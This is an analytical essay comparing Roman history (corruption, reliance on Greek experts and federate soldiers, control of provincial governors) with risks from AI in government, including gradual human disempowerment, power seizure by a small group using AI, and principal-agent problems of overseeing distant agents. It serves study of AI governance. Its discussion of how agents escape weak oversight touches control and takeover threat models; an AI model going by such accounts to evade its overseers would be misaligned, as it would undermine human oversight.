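In Tainter's account of Rome, conquest paid for itself at first. Plunder was so large that by 167 BC the Romans could stop taxing themselves. Afterwards they had to garrison and administer the provinces out of each year's harvest, which barely covered the cost. Emperors made up shortfalls by putting less silver in the coinage, and the main silver coin fell from 98% silver in Nero's time to 1.9% two centuries later. Diocletian and Constantine doubled the army, and taxes apparently doubled between 324 and 364. The decline in the coinage does not prove Tainter's theory, though, because it may have had another cause. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) notes that his 1988 book on collapse never mentions the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain, which could also have reduced the silver in the coins.

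In *Corruption and the Decline of Rome* (1988), the Yale historian Ramsay MacMullen blamed corruption in a broad sense, arguing that officials and commanders gradually turned public power into private income. Officers kept dead soldiers on their rolls and sold long periods of leave. Rich landowners escaped taxes, which then fell on poorer members of their own class. In Numidia, in North Africa, a bronze plaque on a public building listed what a litigant had to pay, and to whom, for a lawsuit to go forward.

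Several of these explanations involve the same shortage of money. Invaders took taxpaying land, plague killed taxpayers, administration became more expensive, and corrupt officials kept some of the remaining revenue. These causes could easily have worked together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Ward-Perkins and Heather also give chance a large role, and Ward-Perkins jokes that with a little more luck in the fifth century he might be writing in the Roman province of Britannia. If chance mattered that much, someone could understand perfectly what happened in the West and still not know what usually happens to states in its position.

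### A Roman match for almost any worry

The German historian Alexander Demandt collected 210 proposed causes of Rome's fall. In The New York Review of Books, the classicist Jasper Griffin picked out some that contradict each other, such as asceticism and hedonism, centralisation and decentralisation, and urbanisation and the decline of cities. Scholars have also dated the start of the decline anywhere from 445 BC, before Rome had an empire, to the fifth century AD.

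With a list this long, a writer can find a Roman precedent for nearly any worry about AI. Diocletian's centralisation fits the fear that AI will concentrate power in a single office, and the barbarian kingdoms fit the fear that it will scatter power among private companies. Writers would find such a match whether or not their worry was justified, so the match has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Political writers have long used Rome in this way. In 1856 Karl Marx saw symptoms of late Roman decay in capitalist Europe. Richard Nixon thought that decadence had brought down Greece and Rome and that the United States was entering the same phase. The two men agreed on little else, so the example of Rome can't explain their different conclusions.

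In *'Decline and fall'* (2026), a paper for the British Academy, Neville Morley and Roland Steinacher argue that people who draw lessons from Rome face two problems. They have to justify choosing Rome over the rest of human history, when Europeans mostly discuss it out of habit. They also have to show that a society without modern industry or technology is relevant to the present. Most political uses of Rome do neither. One example is a meme that Elon Musk likes, in which hardship makes people tough, their success makes life easy, easy lives make people weak, and weak people bring hardship back. People often illustrate it with pictures of classical buildings, but it doesn't identify any event that could confirm or refute it.

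Morley and Steinacher regard it as a great simplification to say that Huns and Germanic peoples destroyed an advanced civilisation, and they cite Heather as an example of this view. They also advise governments to consult specialists in how people use the past rather than historians who claim to find useful analogies. This advice goes further than their argument requires, since they accept that careful comparison can be illuminating, such as reading Cicero to think about populism. Their objections are a good reason to hold Roman comparisons to a higher standard, but not to reject them all in advance.

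In *Feudalism Is Our Future*, an essay in The Atlantic, the journalist Cullen Murphy (2025) takes from MacMullen the idea of a "train of power", the chain of people who turn an order from the centre into action far away. The chain breaks when someone along it profits from ignoring the order, or when the government gives a public task to private parties with interests of their own. Murphy looks for the same pattern in modern contracts. In 2008 Chicago sold 75 years of parking-meter revenue to investors, and the contract requires the city to compensate them when it takes meters out of service. The city therefore has to weigh that cost whenever it considers a project that favours public transport over cars. Private prison contracts usually guarantee a number of inmates, even if the state wants to imprison fewer people.

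The comparison with Rome is useful for suggesting where to look, but these examples would be just as worrying without it, because the contracts themselves show how a private interest can limit what a government does. Murphy's essay shares a weakness with Miller's catalogue of precedents. The contracts in it turned out badly, and although Murphy accepts that privatisation may make sense case by case, the essay gives no examples of contractors who did what the government wanted. A list of bad contracts also doesn't show that the United States is heading towards feudalism. Murphy doesn't insist that it is, and quotes MacMullen's remark that there is no "must" in history.

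### Did private interests break Rome's chain of command?

MacMullen's argument can be turned into a testable claim. If a state hands public functions to parties who profit from departing from its instructions, and it can't easily detect this or replace them, they will carry out its orders less reliably, and the state will become less able to defend and govern itself. This mechanism can operate outside Rome, wherever interests differ, checks are weak, and there are enough steps between the order and the action for the intention to get lost.

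The claim has to include weak checks because the early empire did well while also relying on people with private interests. The richest local landowners sat on city councils, collected taxes for Rome, and paid for baths, temples and aqueducts with their own money. In return, Rome protected their wealth from popular uprisings, and the buildings brought them prestige. In the fourth century, the central bureaucracy took over many of the councils' functions, while taxes on the councillors grew heavier. Councillors who could get imperial posts took them, partly for the tax immunity, and the councils stopped investing in their cities. In this case, the state damaged an institution by taking public work away from private parties. The early empire's army also depended on non-citizens, who made up about half of it and were mostly reliable because they served on good terms, as Devereaux explains in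 ACOUP's *The Queen's Latin or Who Were the Romans, Part V*.

Historians also disagree about whether corruption was any worse in the late empire. Griffin points out that Cicero prosecuted Verres, a governor of Sicily, for everything that people accused a notorious general of more than four centuries later. Yet the empire was still expanding in Cicero's day. MacMullen thought that corruption grew after about AD 250 and, more importantly, that Romans stopped seeing it as wrong and came to see it as normal. Griffin is not persuaded, because the writers who supply MacMullen's best stories condemn the corruption fiercely. Complaints are also poor evidence of a trend, since more of them may survive from one century only because more people wrote about corruption then.

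Devereaux compares an empire to a bridge that stands for twenty years and then collapses. Gravity pulled it down, but gravity had pulled on it every day, so an engineer would ask which support had failed. Bribery among Roman officials was also present all along. A historian who uses it to explain the empire's fall in the fifth century needs to show either that officials took much more than before or that whatever had limited the damage stopped working.

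### The half that survived

The Eastern Empire is the best available test of the claim, because it inherited the same system of government and outlived the Western Empire by almost a thousand years.

| | Western Empire | Eastern Empire |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Large central bureaucracy | The same system |
| Corruption | Widespread | Apparently as bad, judging by stories from Antioch |
| Wealth | Poorer and less urban | Richer, more urban and more densely populated |
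| Centre of power | Moved between Rome, Milan and Ravenna | Constantinople |
| Main enemies | Germanic peoples on a long, exposed frontier | Persia, as well as the Goths and Huns |
| Geography | Invaders could reach taxpaying provinces by land | Sea protected the richest provinces from invaders in the Balkans |
| Outcome | No emperor in Italy after 476 | Lost Egypt and Syria by 650 but lasted until 1453 |

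The eastern half of the Roman Empire also had corruption and a costly bureaucracy, but it survived the fifth century. This rules out the simplest versions of both MacMullen's and Tainter's explanations for the fall of the West, although MacMullen never said that corruption was the only cause. Tainter's theory allows for survival through simplification, which fits the East fairly well from the seventh century onwards. After losing its richest provinces to Arab armies, the East merged civil and military offices and tied each district to its own troops. But it had already survived the fifth century without simplifying much, so Tainter's theory can't account for that period without some other factor, such as greater wealth.

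A weaker version of the claim about private interests is still consistent with the comparison. In Griffin's view, both halves may have lost money and soldiers to corruption, while only the West faced enough pressure for the loss to be fatal. He thinks the Germanic peoples were much harder to deal with than the Persians, and that the East could survive vices that the West could not. Devereaux, however, thinks the East arguably had the worse security problem. If so, something else must explain the difference in outcome. Ward-Perkins suggests geography, because a narrow stretch of sea kept invaders in the Balkans away from the rich provinces of Asia Minor and the Near East.

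The two halves of the empire differed in at least four important ways, and two cases are too few to work out how much of the outcome was due to corruption. There is also no measure of how much public money officials stole in each half, and a few shocking stories from Antioch don't establish that the amounts were equal. The East shows that a state can survive for a very long time while officials widely profit from public office, but not that the practice was harmless or that the West would have fallen without it.

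### What could carry over to AI in government

Governments that use AI to assess tax returns, benefit claims or criminal evidence will usually buy it from a company, so the part of the argument about suppliers applies directly. A supplier may profit from hiding faults or from making its system hard to replace, even if the AI has no aims of its own.

Murphy describes a case involving much simpler software. In the late 1990s the British Post Office computerised its accounts with a system from a company that Fujitsu later acquired. Faults in the software led the Post Office to wrongly accuse hundreds of local postmasters of theft. Several went to prison, and some killed themselves. Murphy blames a secretive organisation in which responsibility was so dispersed that people could easily conceal mistakes. The trade publication Computer Weekly investigated, and a television drama later brought the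 case to a wide audience. The software had no goals of its own, but the organisations around it had reasons not to admit that it was wrong, and the people it harmed could not easily prove it.

The comparison with Rome is much weaker if the AI is the party with its own interests. Roman officials took bribes to enrich themselves and their families, but an AI system has no family to provide for. As with the Praetorian Guard comparison, we can't learn from Roman history whether an AI system has some other motive.

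AI could also shorten the chain of command. MacMullen's emperors depended on thousands of people, any of whom could sell a decision or ignore an order. A government that replaced those people with AI systems might get its instructions carried out more exactly than any emperor did. This would remove the Roman problem, but it would also remove the officials who might refuse an unlawful order, which is one way a small group could use AI to seize power. MacMullen's account doesn't support concern about this danger, because the danger comes from orders being carried out too reliably.

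Roman officials cheated separately and in different ways, so an honest governor in one province could make up for a bad one elsewhere. If every government office uses the same AI model, a fault in the model can produce the same wrong decision in all of them on the same day. However, an auditor can run thousands of test cases through a software system and compare the results, which no emperor could do with his judges. This helps only if the supplier's contract allows the audit and someone in the government is able to carry it out.

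The loss of administrative skill after Rome's fall may be more useful for thinking about AI than the corruption before it. Heather points out that wealthy Romans studied a particular kind of Latin because it led to jobs in the imperial bureaucracy. When the bureaucracy disappeared, so did the jobs and the education that went with them. According to Devereaux, the new kings in the West wanted to govern in the Roman way but could not find enough literate people to do it. They increasingly relied on bishops and other clergy, because the Church had kept training people in law and administration for its own purposes.

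In the West, government collapsed first and the jobs went with it, whereas AI could remove the jobs while the government was still working normally. But in both cases the skills would disappear because few people spend years learning something no employer wants. After a serious failure or a dispute with its AI supplier, a government might then discover that it no longer had anyone who could do the work or judge whether the system was doing it properly. It could guard against this by paying some staff to keep handling real cases, which would give it a reserve of skilled people like the one the Church accidentally gave the kings.

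Researchers could check this by comparing agencies that have automated similar decisions. If skill matters as the Roman case suggests, agencies that keep experienced caseworkers should find and correct faulty decisions sooner than agencies that have let them go. If the number of intermediaries matters, as MacMullen's argument implies, corrections should take longer where more contractors stand between the agency and the people who can change the software. An agency with few caseworkers, many contractors and quick corrections would count against both ideas, and its methods would be worth studying.

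## Rome's reliance on Greek experts, patrons and foreign soldiers

People can lose skills and influence even while their government still works, because someone else does the job better. Gupta (2026), in *The Gradual Disempowerment of the Roman Empire*, looks for examples in the thinking, politics and war that Romans handed to others. Gupta takes the fear of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues raised about AI and applies it to Rome.

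### Why institutions might stop serving people

The argument starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people a reasonable amount of what they want. People secure some of this deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and get the rest because these institutions cannot run without them. A government that wants revenue and a capable army has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated, whether or not it cares about them. The Roman historian Tacitus saw the same dependence, writing that peace requires soldiers, soldiers require pay, and pay requires taxes (quoted by michaelgheller in *Bang, The Roman Empire*).

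AI could remove this reason to look after people. Once machines do a job better or more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff loses customers to one that doesn't, and a government that insists on human officials or soldiers falls behind its rivals. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, but together they produce institutions that no longer depend on people. The deliberate controls also weaken, because someone without wages has little influence as a customer, and a state that taxes AI profits and relies on machines for its defence can ignore its voters at less risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on revenue from natural resources and so need less from their citizens. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although its government still needs Norwegian workers and taxpayers.

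The losses would also reinforce one another. Companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. Eventually people might be unable to regain their influence or even meet their basic needs.

Being needed does not always protect people, however. David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". But Roman slave owners needed slaves to work the mines and the great estates, and treated many of them brutally. The slaves lacked the power to leave or to stop working. Need seems to help people only when they can withhold what others want from them. The argument still holds, because it requires only that need has been one of the things protecting people, but this objection means that bargaining power matters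 more than employment as such.

Wiblin also asked why people would not own the AI systems and grow richer. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is imperfect because the aristocrats lost ground to manufacturers who legally owned their factories. If the public owned the AI systems, the new wealth would belong to the public until somebody changed the law or stopped enforcing it. Duvenaud called this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and accepted that people might keep a small share of the wealth forever.

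### Greek doctors, tutors and secretaries

The Romans conquered Greece and then relied on Greeks for much of their intellectual work. According to Gupta, most physicians in Rome were Greek, and many of them were slaves. Elite families gave their children Greek tutors, often also slaves, and some sent their sons to Greece to finish their education. Traditionalists such as Cato the Elder objected to Greek medicine, but the army needed doctors whose treatments worked. Julius Caesar gave Greek physicians citizenship in 46 BC, and Augustus exempted them from taxes after the physician Musa cured him in 23 BC.

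Gupta goes too far in claiming that Greeks did all the jobs that involved thinking. The essay itself says that Latins kept the jobs in law, the army, the magistracies and the Senate, which also involve thinking. Gupta also says that most surviving narratives of Roman history are by Greeks, from Polybius to Cassius Dio, but Livy, Sallust and Tacitus all wrote in Latin.

Some of the other evidence has little to do with skilled work. Geneticists studied 48 people from in and around imperial Rome and found that only two belonged to the genetic cluster typical of the region's Iron Age inhabitants. Gupta reads this as a sign of Greeks spreading across the empire as they took on intellectual tasks, but ancestry does not show whether a person was a physician or a dock worker. The essay also cites graffiti from a brothel in Pompeii, where about a third of the names were Greek. Roman owners often gave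 their slaves Greek names, though, regardless of where the slaves came from.

Greeks also held power at court. The emperor Claudius, who reigned from 41 to 54, relied on two Greek freedmen (former slaves). Narcissus handled his correspondence and Pallas his finances, and both became enormously rich. Gupta takes their violent deaths as evidence that Rome could remove Greeks who became too powerful.

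Tacitus's account of the same events is less reassuring. In 48 Narcissus gave the order to execute Claudius's wife Messalina. Pallas then supported the emperor's marriage to Agrippina and urged him to adopt her son, Nero. When Nero became emperor, Agrippina drove Narcissus, her old opponent, to his death. Pallas lost his post a year later, and Tacitus reports a belief that Nero eventually had him poisoned for his money. Both men fell in court feuds, after Pallas had already helped to choose the next emperor. Claudius had kept formal authority over every important decision, but the people who managed his letters and money could influence what he decided.

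Later emperors gave these posts to equestrians, members of the wealthy order just below the senators. Gupta describes this as a move from agents who depended entirely on the emperor to agents with careers and reputations to protect. The change probably made the administration more accountable, but it also gave power to men who could hope to become emperor themselves, as former slaves could not. In 217 the equestrian Macrinus, who commanded the Praetorian Guard, had the emperor Caracalla murdered and took his place.

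By then many people were both Greek and Roman, so the change did not simply return jobs from Greeks to Romans either. Cassius Dio, the historian who recorded the auction of the throne, came from a Greek-speaking city in what is now Turkey. He wrote in Greek and was twice consul of Rome.

Gupta thinks the arrangement served Rome well until the Latin West lost its knowledge of Greek. Augustine, who wrote in North Africa around 400, was not fluent in Greek. Medieval scribes skipped Greek passages and noted that they could not be read. Western scholars later recovered many of the texts through Byzantium and Arabic translations. Gupta concludes that people can safely delegate intellectual work as long as they understand the language it is done in and could do it again themselves. Otherwise, they may regress badly if their helpers disappear.

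Delegation probably did not cause the loss of Greek, though. Educated Romans knew Greek best during the centuries when they relied on Greeks most. The emperor Marcus Aurelius wrote his private *Meditations* in Greek. Tutors taught their pupils their skills, whereas doctors and secretaries did work that their employers then did not have to learn. People in the West forgot Greek later, as their contact with the East weakened and fewer of them had a reason to study it.

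The regression was also narrower than the essay suggests. Devereaux points out that writers went on producing important works from the fourth century to the seventh. Greek philosophy and science suffered more, and by the early sixth century access to them in the West depended on a handful of people. One of them, the Roman aristocrat Boethius, set out to translate all of Plato and Aristotle into Latin, but King Theoderic executed him when he had finished only some of the works on logic. For centuries afterward, western scholars had little else of Aristotle to read.

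### From voters to clients

Under the Republic, male citizens elected the magistrates and fought in the legions. Many poorer citizens had a patron, a richer man who gave them food, money or legal help in return for support, including votes. Gupta describes what happened to them politically as a shift "from citizens to clients".

Roman rulers came to need ordinary Romans much less for money or for war, and ordinary Romans lost their vote, a sequence that resembles the one Kulveit and colleagues fear. After 167 BC the state no longer taxed its citizens directly, and by AD 23 long-serving professionals, about half of them non-citizens, did the fighting. The emperor Tiberius had moved the choice of magistrates from the popular assemblies to the Senate in AD 14, and Tacitus says that the people did no more than grumble.

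The loss of the vote may have had another cause, however. The armies that destroyed the Republic consisted largely of citizens, and their generals needed them badly. Those soldiers used their bargaining power to get land and money, not to protect elections. After Rome's poor lost the vote, emperors went on giving them free grain for centuries, partly for fear of riots. People whose work nobody needs may still be able to get a living from a government that fears them, though this would be harder if the government's police were machines.

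### Soldiers who became Romans and soldiers who could not

According to ACOUP, the early empire kept its non-citizen soldiers, the auxiliaries, loyal through their terms of service. An auxiliary earned perhaps five-sixths of a legionary's wage, and after about 20 years of service he and his children became citizens. In AD 69 the Batavian chieftain Julius Civilis led around 4,500 auxiliaries, roughly 3% of the total, into revolt. The citizen legions had a worse record, since about a quarter of them had mutinied on the Rhine in AD 14.

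After 212, when nearly all free people in the empire became citizens, Rome no longer needed a separate force of non-citizens. When it was short of soldiers again in the fourth century, it signed treaties with Germanic-speaking kings, who supplied men known as federates.

| | Auxiliaries | Federates |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | Augustus to AD 212 | Fourth and fifth centuries |
| Payment | Regular wages | Land, often in war-damaged frontier areas |
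| Commanders | Roman officers | Their own leaders and kings |
| Prospects | Citizenship after about 20 years | No regular way to become Roman |
| Record | Mostly reliable | Fought against Rome about as often as for it |

ACOUP calls the federates the central cause of the collapse in the West, but its account shows that they were also a result of the state's earlier shortage of money. Emperors turned to federates because land cost the treasury less than wages. Federate kings later made the shortage worse by taking provinces for themselves. Historians are likely to see the federates as a cause if they begin the story in 376 and as a symptom if they begin in 235, and both views are partly right.

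Rome's history gives no simple lesson about trusting outsiders. Demandt's list of proposed causes, in the University of Washington's *210 Reasons for decline of Roman Empire*, includes both the granting of citizenship and weak integration. ACOUP's account is better than most because it compares two arrangements within one empire and explains why they turned out differently. But the auxiliaries served a richer state that faced weaker enemies, which may account for some of their loyalty.

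Ptolemaic Egypt gives the explanation some independent support. In 217 BC its Greek-speaking kings armed native Egyptians as heavy infantry, who helped them win the battle of Raphia. The kings apparently still paid and respected these men less than their Greek-speaking troops, and a great revolt followed. Historians dispute the connection, but if ACOUP is right about it, the kings treated the Egyptians badly despite needing them. Unlike most slaves, the Egyptians had the weapons and training to fight back.

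The comparison with AI is weakest on this point, because Greeks and Goths were people. Rome could tax them, and they could marry, become citizens and raise Roman children. ACOUP estimates very roughly that by 212 about four million Romans owed their citizenship to a family member's service in the auxiliaries. The old Latin families lost their monopoly on power this way, but human beings in general lost nothing. AI systems could not join the ruling group so harmlessly. Repeating what worked best with the auxiliaries, by giving AI systems votes and property, would hand them the influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear people will lose.

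Federates also had ambitions, which an AI system may lack. This weakens the comparison, but not the gradual disempowerment argument, which does not depend on whether AI systems have ambitions.

### Is delegation safe while people can still do the work?

Gupta's lesson is that people who delegate should keep the key decisions and be able to do the work themselves. The federates fit this lesson well, because an emperor who could not afford his own army had no good way to respond when they turned on him. The case of Claudius shows that formally keeping the decisions is not enough.

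Greek medicine is harder to reconcile with Gupta's standard. Few Romans could have treated their own illnesses as well as a Greek physician, so by that standard they were exposed for centuries. Yet this dependence did them little harm, because the many Greek physicians competed for patients and had no way of acting together. Being unable to do a job matters less when several independent people or firms can do it. A hospital that relied on AI to read its scans would be safer with several suppliers than with one, although systems trained on similar data might make the same mistakes.

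Some direct evidence now exists on whether people who use AI lose their skills, and much of it comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use this procedure to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it for other patients. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs further testing, because it comes from a single before-and-after study. Something else, such as the mix of patients, could have changed at the same time.

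A newer trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a rough substitute for counting adenomas. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the starting rate, so these doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned much from the software.

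The Norwegian trial does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. Each doctor used AI for only 69 to 312 examinations. Neither study can show what happens to people who train with AI from the beginning and never learn to work without it. Those people would be the closer parallel to a generation in the West that grew up without Greek.

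Other studies that Sánchez reviews suggest that a person can remain in charge and still add little. In one trial, a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained to use AI. In another, physicians scored 74% on written cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%. That is only one trial with written cases, but results like these would give an employer a reason to remove the physician, which is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Refusing to delegate also means giving up benefits. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand and cut scan-reading work by 44%.

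Gupta also worries that AI agents will increasingly communicate in forms that no human understands natively, and gives the language Lean as an example. Lean is a poor one, because its designers made it for writing mathematical proofs that a small program can check. A mathematician who understands a theorem's statement can rely on the checked proof without being able to reproduce it, so checking can partly replace the ability to do the work. Nobody has a comparable way to check a court judgment or a budget, which makes Gupta's lesson more persuasive for government than for mathematics.

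### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička, writing in August 2026, thinks that people would fight back long before they lost their influence. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors, for example, can ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. Fear of advanced AI could therefore lead to strikes, bans or violence before the technology arrives, and affect whether it arrives at all. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

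Countries would also respond differently. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Communist Party in China can control how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore expects many branching paths rather than a single smooth decline across the whole world, though some paths might still end in disempowerment. Rome gives this view modest support. According to Gupta, resentment of Greek officials contributed to their replacement, so dependence on them did not keep growing. But emperors could replace Greek secretaries because equestrians could do the work about as well. People might not be able to replace an AI system that did the work much better than they could.

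Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They expect those who resist automation to lose out to those who accept it, which would shrink the differences between countries as the more automated ones grew richer and stronger. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud accepted that millions of people without jobs would have more time to protest, but he thought governments would respond by restricting their freedom to do so. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that past societies' success in correcting themselves does not guarantee that future ones will succeed.

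A strike works by withholding labour that an employer needs, so the history of strikes does not settle the matter. Hollywood's writers could bargain in 2023 because the studios could not yet make films without them. If AI could write the films, a strike would cost the studios very little. Jedlička's examples show what people can do while they are still needed, but Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens afterwards. To answer them, Jedlička would have to show that people can win protections early and keep them once their labour has lost its value. An early test would be whether rules that reserve certain jobs or decisions for people survive when competitors without such rules become much cheaper.

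## Roman provincial governors and the control of distant agents

Unlike the Greek doctors and secretaries who worked in Roman households, provincial governors worked where their superiors could not watch them. When Cicero governed Cilicia, in what is now southern Turkey, in 51 BC, he complained to his friend Atticus that a letter from Rome had taken 47 days to reach him, even by fast courier. A governor who asked the Senate a question might wait three months for the answer, and a war could begin or end in that time.

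The governor commanded the province's troops, judged its most serious cases and could demand grain, money and lodging from its people. Private companies collected many of the taxes, but they needed his cooperation, so a corrupt governor could take a share of their profits. Many governors had borrowed heavily to win elections in Rome and needed money to repay their creditors. Nobody could prosecute them until they left office.

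Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal, here the Senate and later the emperor, hands a task to an agent who has interests or knowledge of his own. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) lists three information gaps that cause trouble: the principal may not see what the agent does, may not know what sort of agent he has hired, or may know about misconduct without being able to prove it. Rome had all three. Senators could not see what happened in Sicily, they often assigned provinces by lot, and Sicilians who witnessed misconduct still had to prove it to a court in Rome.

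### Trying governors after they came home

Roman lawmakers first capped what a governor could demand from his province for expenses, in a law that Famous Trials' *The Trial of Gaius Verres* dates to 198 BC. In 149 BC they created the extortion court, which Dickinson College Commentaries' *The Roman Extortion Court* describes as Rome's first permanent criminal court. It dealt mainly with recovering money that officials had extorted. According to Richardson (1987), it was provincials' most important means of acting against a bad governor for about three centuries.

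The victims had little control over the legal process. Atkinson explains in *Cicero and the Trial of Verres* that the original procedure was open only to citizens, so non-citizens could not have presented their own case. According to Famous Trials, however, only foreigners brought actions under this law. Both accounts can be right if the foreigners were the injured party and a Roman had to speak for them.

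The choice of jurors caused more trouble. Senators filled the first juries, and many of them had governed provinces or hoped to. In the 120s BC the reforming tribune Gaius Gracchus gave the juries to equestrians, but equestrians also ran the tax-collecting companies. In 92 BC an equestrian jury convicted Publius Rutilius Rufus, who had helped to restrain the tax collectors in the province of Asia. He went into exile among the people he had supposedly robbed, and they welcomed him. The dictator Sulla returned the juries to the senators about ten years later.

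Gaius Verres governed Sicily from 73 to 71 BC. Cicero, who prosecuted him in 70, accused him of taking 40 million sesterces. By Cicero's account, Verres boasted that he would keep one year's takings for himself, give another year's to his lawyers and protectors, and save the richest year's for his jurors. His defenders tried to delay the trial until the following year, when his friends would hold the most useful offices. So Cicero skipped the usual long opening speech and called his witnesses at once, and Verres went into exile before the trial finished.

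The court could evidently work, but Verres's case is poor evidence that it usually did. Cicero was an exceptionally able prosecutor who wanted to make his name. The senators were also about to lose their monopoly on criminal juries, and Dickinson College Commentaries describes how Cicero played on the sense of crisis. Most of what we know about Verres comes from Cicero's speeches, most of which he never delivered. Famous Trials blames corrupt courts for the generally weak enforcement of the laws on provincial extortion.

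### Short terms and Caesar's long one

A governor normally served for one year and then became a private citizen again, which exposed him to prosecution. But Rome elected only a few senior magistrates each year, and as it conquered more provinces it ran short of men to govern them. The Senate responded by extending governors' terms. Verres served for three years because the war against Spartacus kept his intended successor away.

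Short terms also gave dishonest governors a reason to steal quickly. The emperor Tiberius, who reigned from AD 14 to 37, left many governors in place for years. The historian Josephus reports that he justified this with a story about a wounded man who asked a passer-by not to brush the flies off his sores, because those flies had already eaten and hungry ones would replace them. Long terms may reduce theft, but they give a governor time to win the loyalty of an army.

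In 59 BC Julius Caesar obtained a five-year command in northern Italy and Illyricum, across the Adriatic, and the Senate added southern Gaul. His allies extended the command for another five years in 55. Caesar used it to conquer the rest of Gaul, though nobody had instructed him to. The war made him rich and gave him a large, experienced army that was loyal to him personally. When his enemies in the Senate demanded that he give up his command, he led a legion across the Rubicon, the river at the edge of his province, and began the civil war that made him dictator. Roman law already prohibited governors from taking troops outside their provinces without permission, but by 49 BC only another army could have enforced such restrictions against Caesar. Drogula's *The Lex Porcia and the Development of Legal Restraints on Roman Governors* traces how they developed.

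The Roman biographer Suetonius reports that Caesar looked at the enemy dead after his victory at Pharsalus and said that a court would have condemned him if he had not turned to his soldiers for help. Historians disagree about how likely a prosecution was. If Caesar did fear one, the threat of prosecution, which was meant to keep governors honest, gave the strongest of them a reason to rebel.

### Augustus's deputies and the prefect of Egypt

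Augustus, Caesar's heir, kept most of the provinces with armies for himself. From 27 BC he governed them through legates, deputies whom he appointed and could dismiss. Senators chosen by lot still governed most of the peaceful provinces for a year at a time. According to Cassius Dio, governors now received a fixed salary. A legate who served well could also hope for better posts, so he had more to lose by stealing.

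Legates did not control their provinces' money. A procurator, usually an equestrian, handled taxes and soldiers' pay and reported directly to the emperor, so the two officials could inform on each other. After Boudica's revolt in Britain in AD 60 or 61, the procurator Julius Classicianus wrote to Rome that the governor's harshness was prolonging the war. Nero sent one of his freedmen to investigate and soon replaced the governor. Tacitus thought Classicianus had acted out of personal spite. If so, the emperor learned about the problem partly because the two men disliked each other.

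This closer supervision made it harder for governors to do useful things. After a serious fire in Nicomedia around AD 110, Pliny the Younger, who was governing Bithynia in what is now northern Turkey, asked the emperor Trajan for permission to set up a fire brigade of 150 men. Trajan refused because he feared any such association would turn into a political club.

Egypt supplied much of Rome's grain, and Augustus thought it too dangerous to entrust to a senator. He barred senators from visiting without permission and gave the province to an equestrian prefect, whose lower rank should have kept him from aspiring to the throne. Dio writes that the first prefect, Cornelius Gallus, put up statues of himself all over Egypt and had his achievements carved on the pyramids. Augustus dismissed him, and he killed himself. A prefect could still help someone else take the throne. In AD 69, Tiberius Julius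 Alexander had his troops swear allegiance to Vespasian, a general fighting in Judaea, who became emperor that year.

Augustus's system kept governors from overthrowing an emperor for more than ninety years. When the legate of Dalmatia tried in AD 42, his soldiers abandoned him within days. Then in 68 and 69 Galba, Vitellius and Vespasian each used provincial armies to become emperor, and Septimius Severus did the same in 193.

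### Diocletian divides the job

Diocletian, who came to power in 284 after decades of usurpations, roughly doubled the number of provinces, to about a hundred. He and his successors also transferred command of the troops from most civil governors to separate generals. In those provinces, no single official now controlled both the troops and the tax revenue that a rebellion needed.

Revolts by civil governors became rare, but generals continued to rebel. Magnentius and Magnus Maximus were army officers when they seized power in the West, in 350 and 383 respectively. The larger administration was also expensive and may have added to the shortage of money that weakened the Western Empire.

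More officials also meant more people who could make accusations. In 355, enemies of the general Silvanus forged letters to make him look like a traitor. Ammianus Marcellinus, a historian and officer who joined the mission sent against him, writes that Silvanus proclaimed himself emperor because he expected to die anyway. The emperor's men had him killed within a month. If Ammianus is right, a false accusation drove a loyal general to rebel.

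### When does honesty pay?

A simple economic model brings these remedies together. An agent can cheat and gain *G*. With probability *p* the principal catches and punishes him, and he then loses *L*, which includes any salary, career and reputation he would have kept by staying honest. The agent stays honest if

*p* × *L* ≥ *G*.

Suppose an agent gains 10 by cheating and loses 40 if punished. At a 30% chance of punishment, his expected loss is 12, so he stays honest, but at 20% it is only 8, so he cheats. The dividing line is 25%. The principal could also keep him honest at 20% by raising the loss above 50, for instance with a better salary. This is the usual economic case for paying officials well when they are hard to watch.

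The penalties in the extortion court look weak by this standard. Under the original law, a convicted governor only had to repay what he had taken. If that were his whole loss, *L* would equal *G*, and theft would be worthwhile unless he was certain to be caught. A later law made him repay double, which lowers the chance of punishment needed to deter him to 50%. Conviction also brought disgrace, so the real loss was larger, but governors knew that conviction was far from certain.

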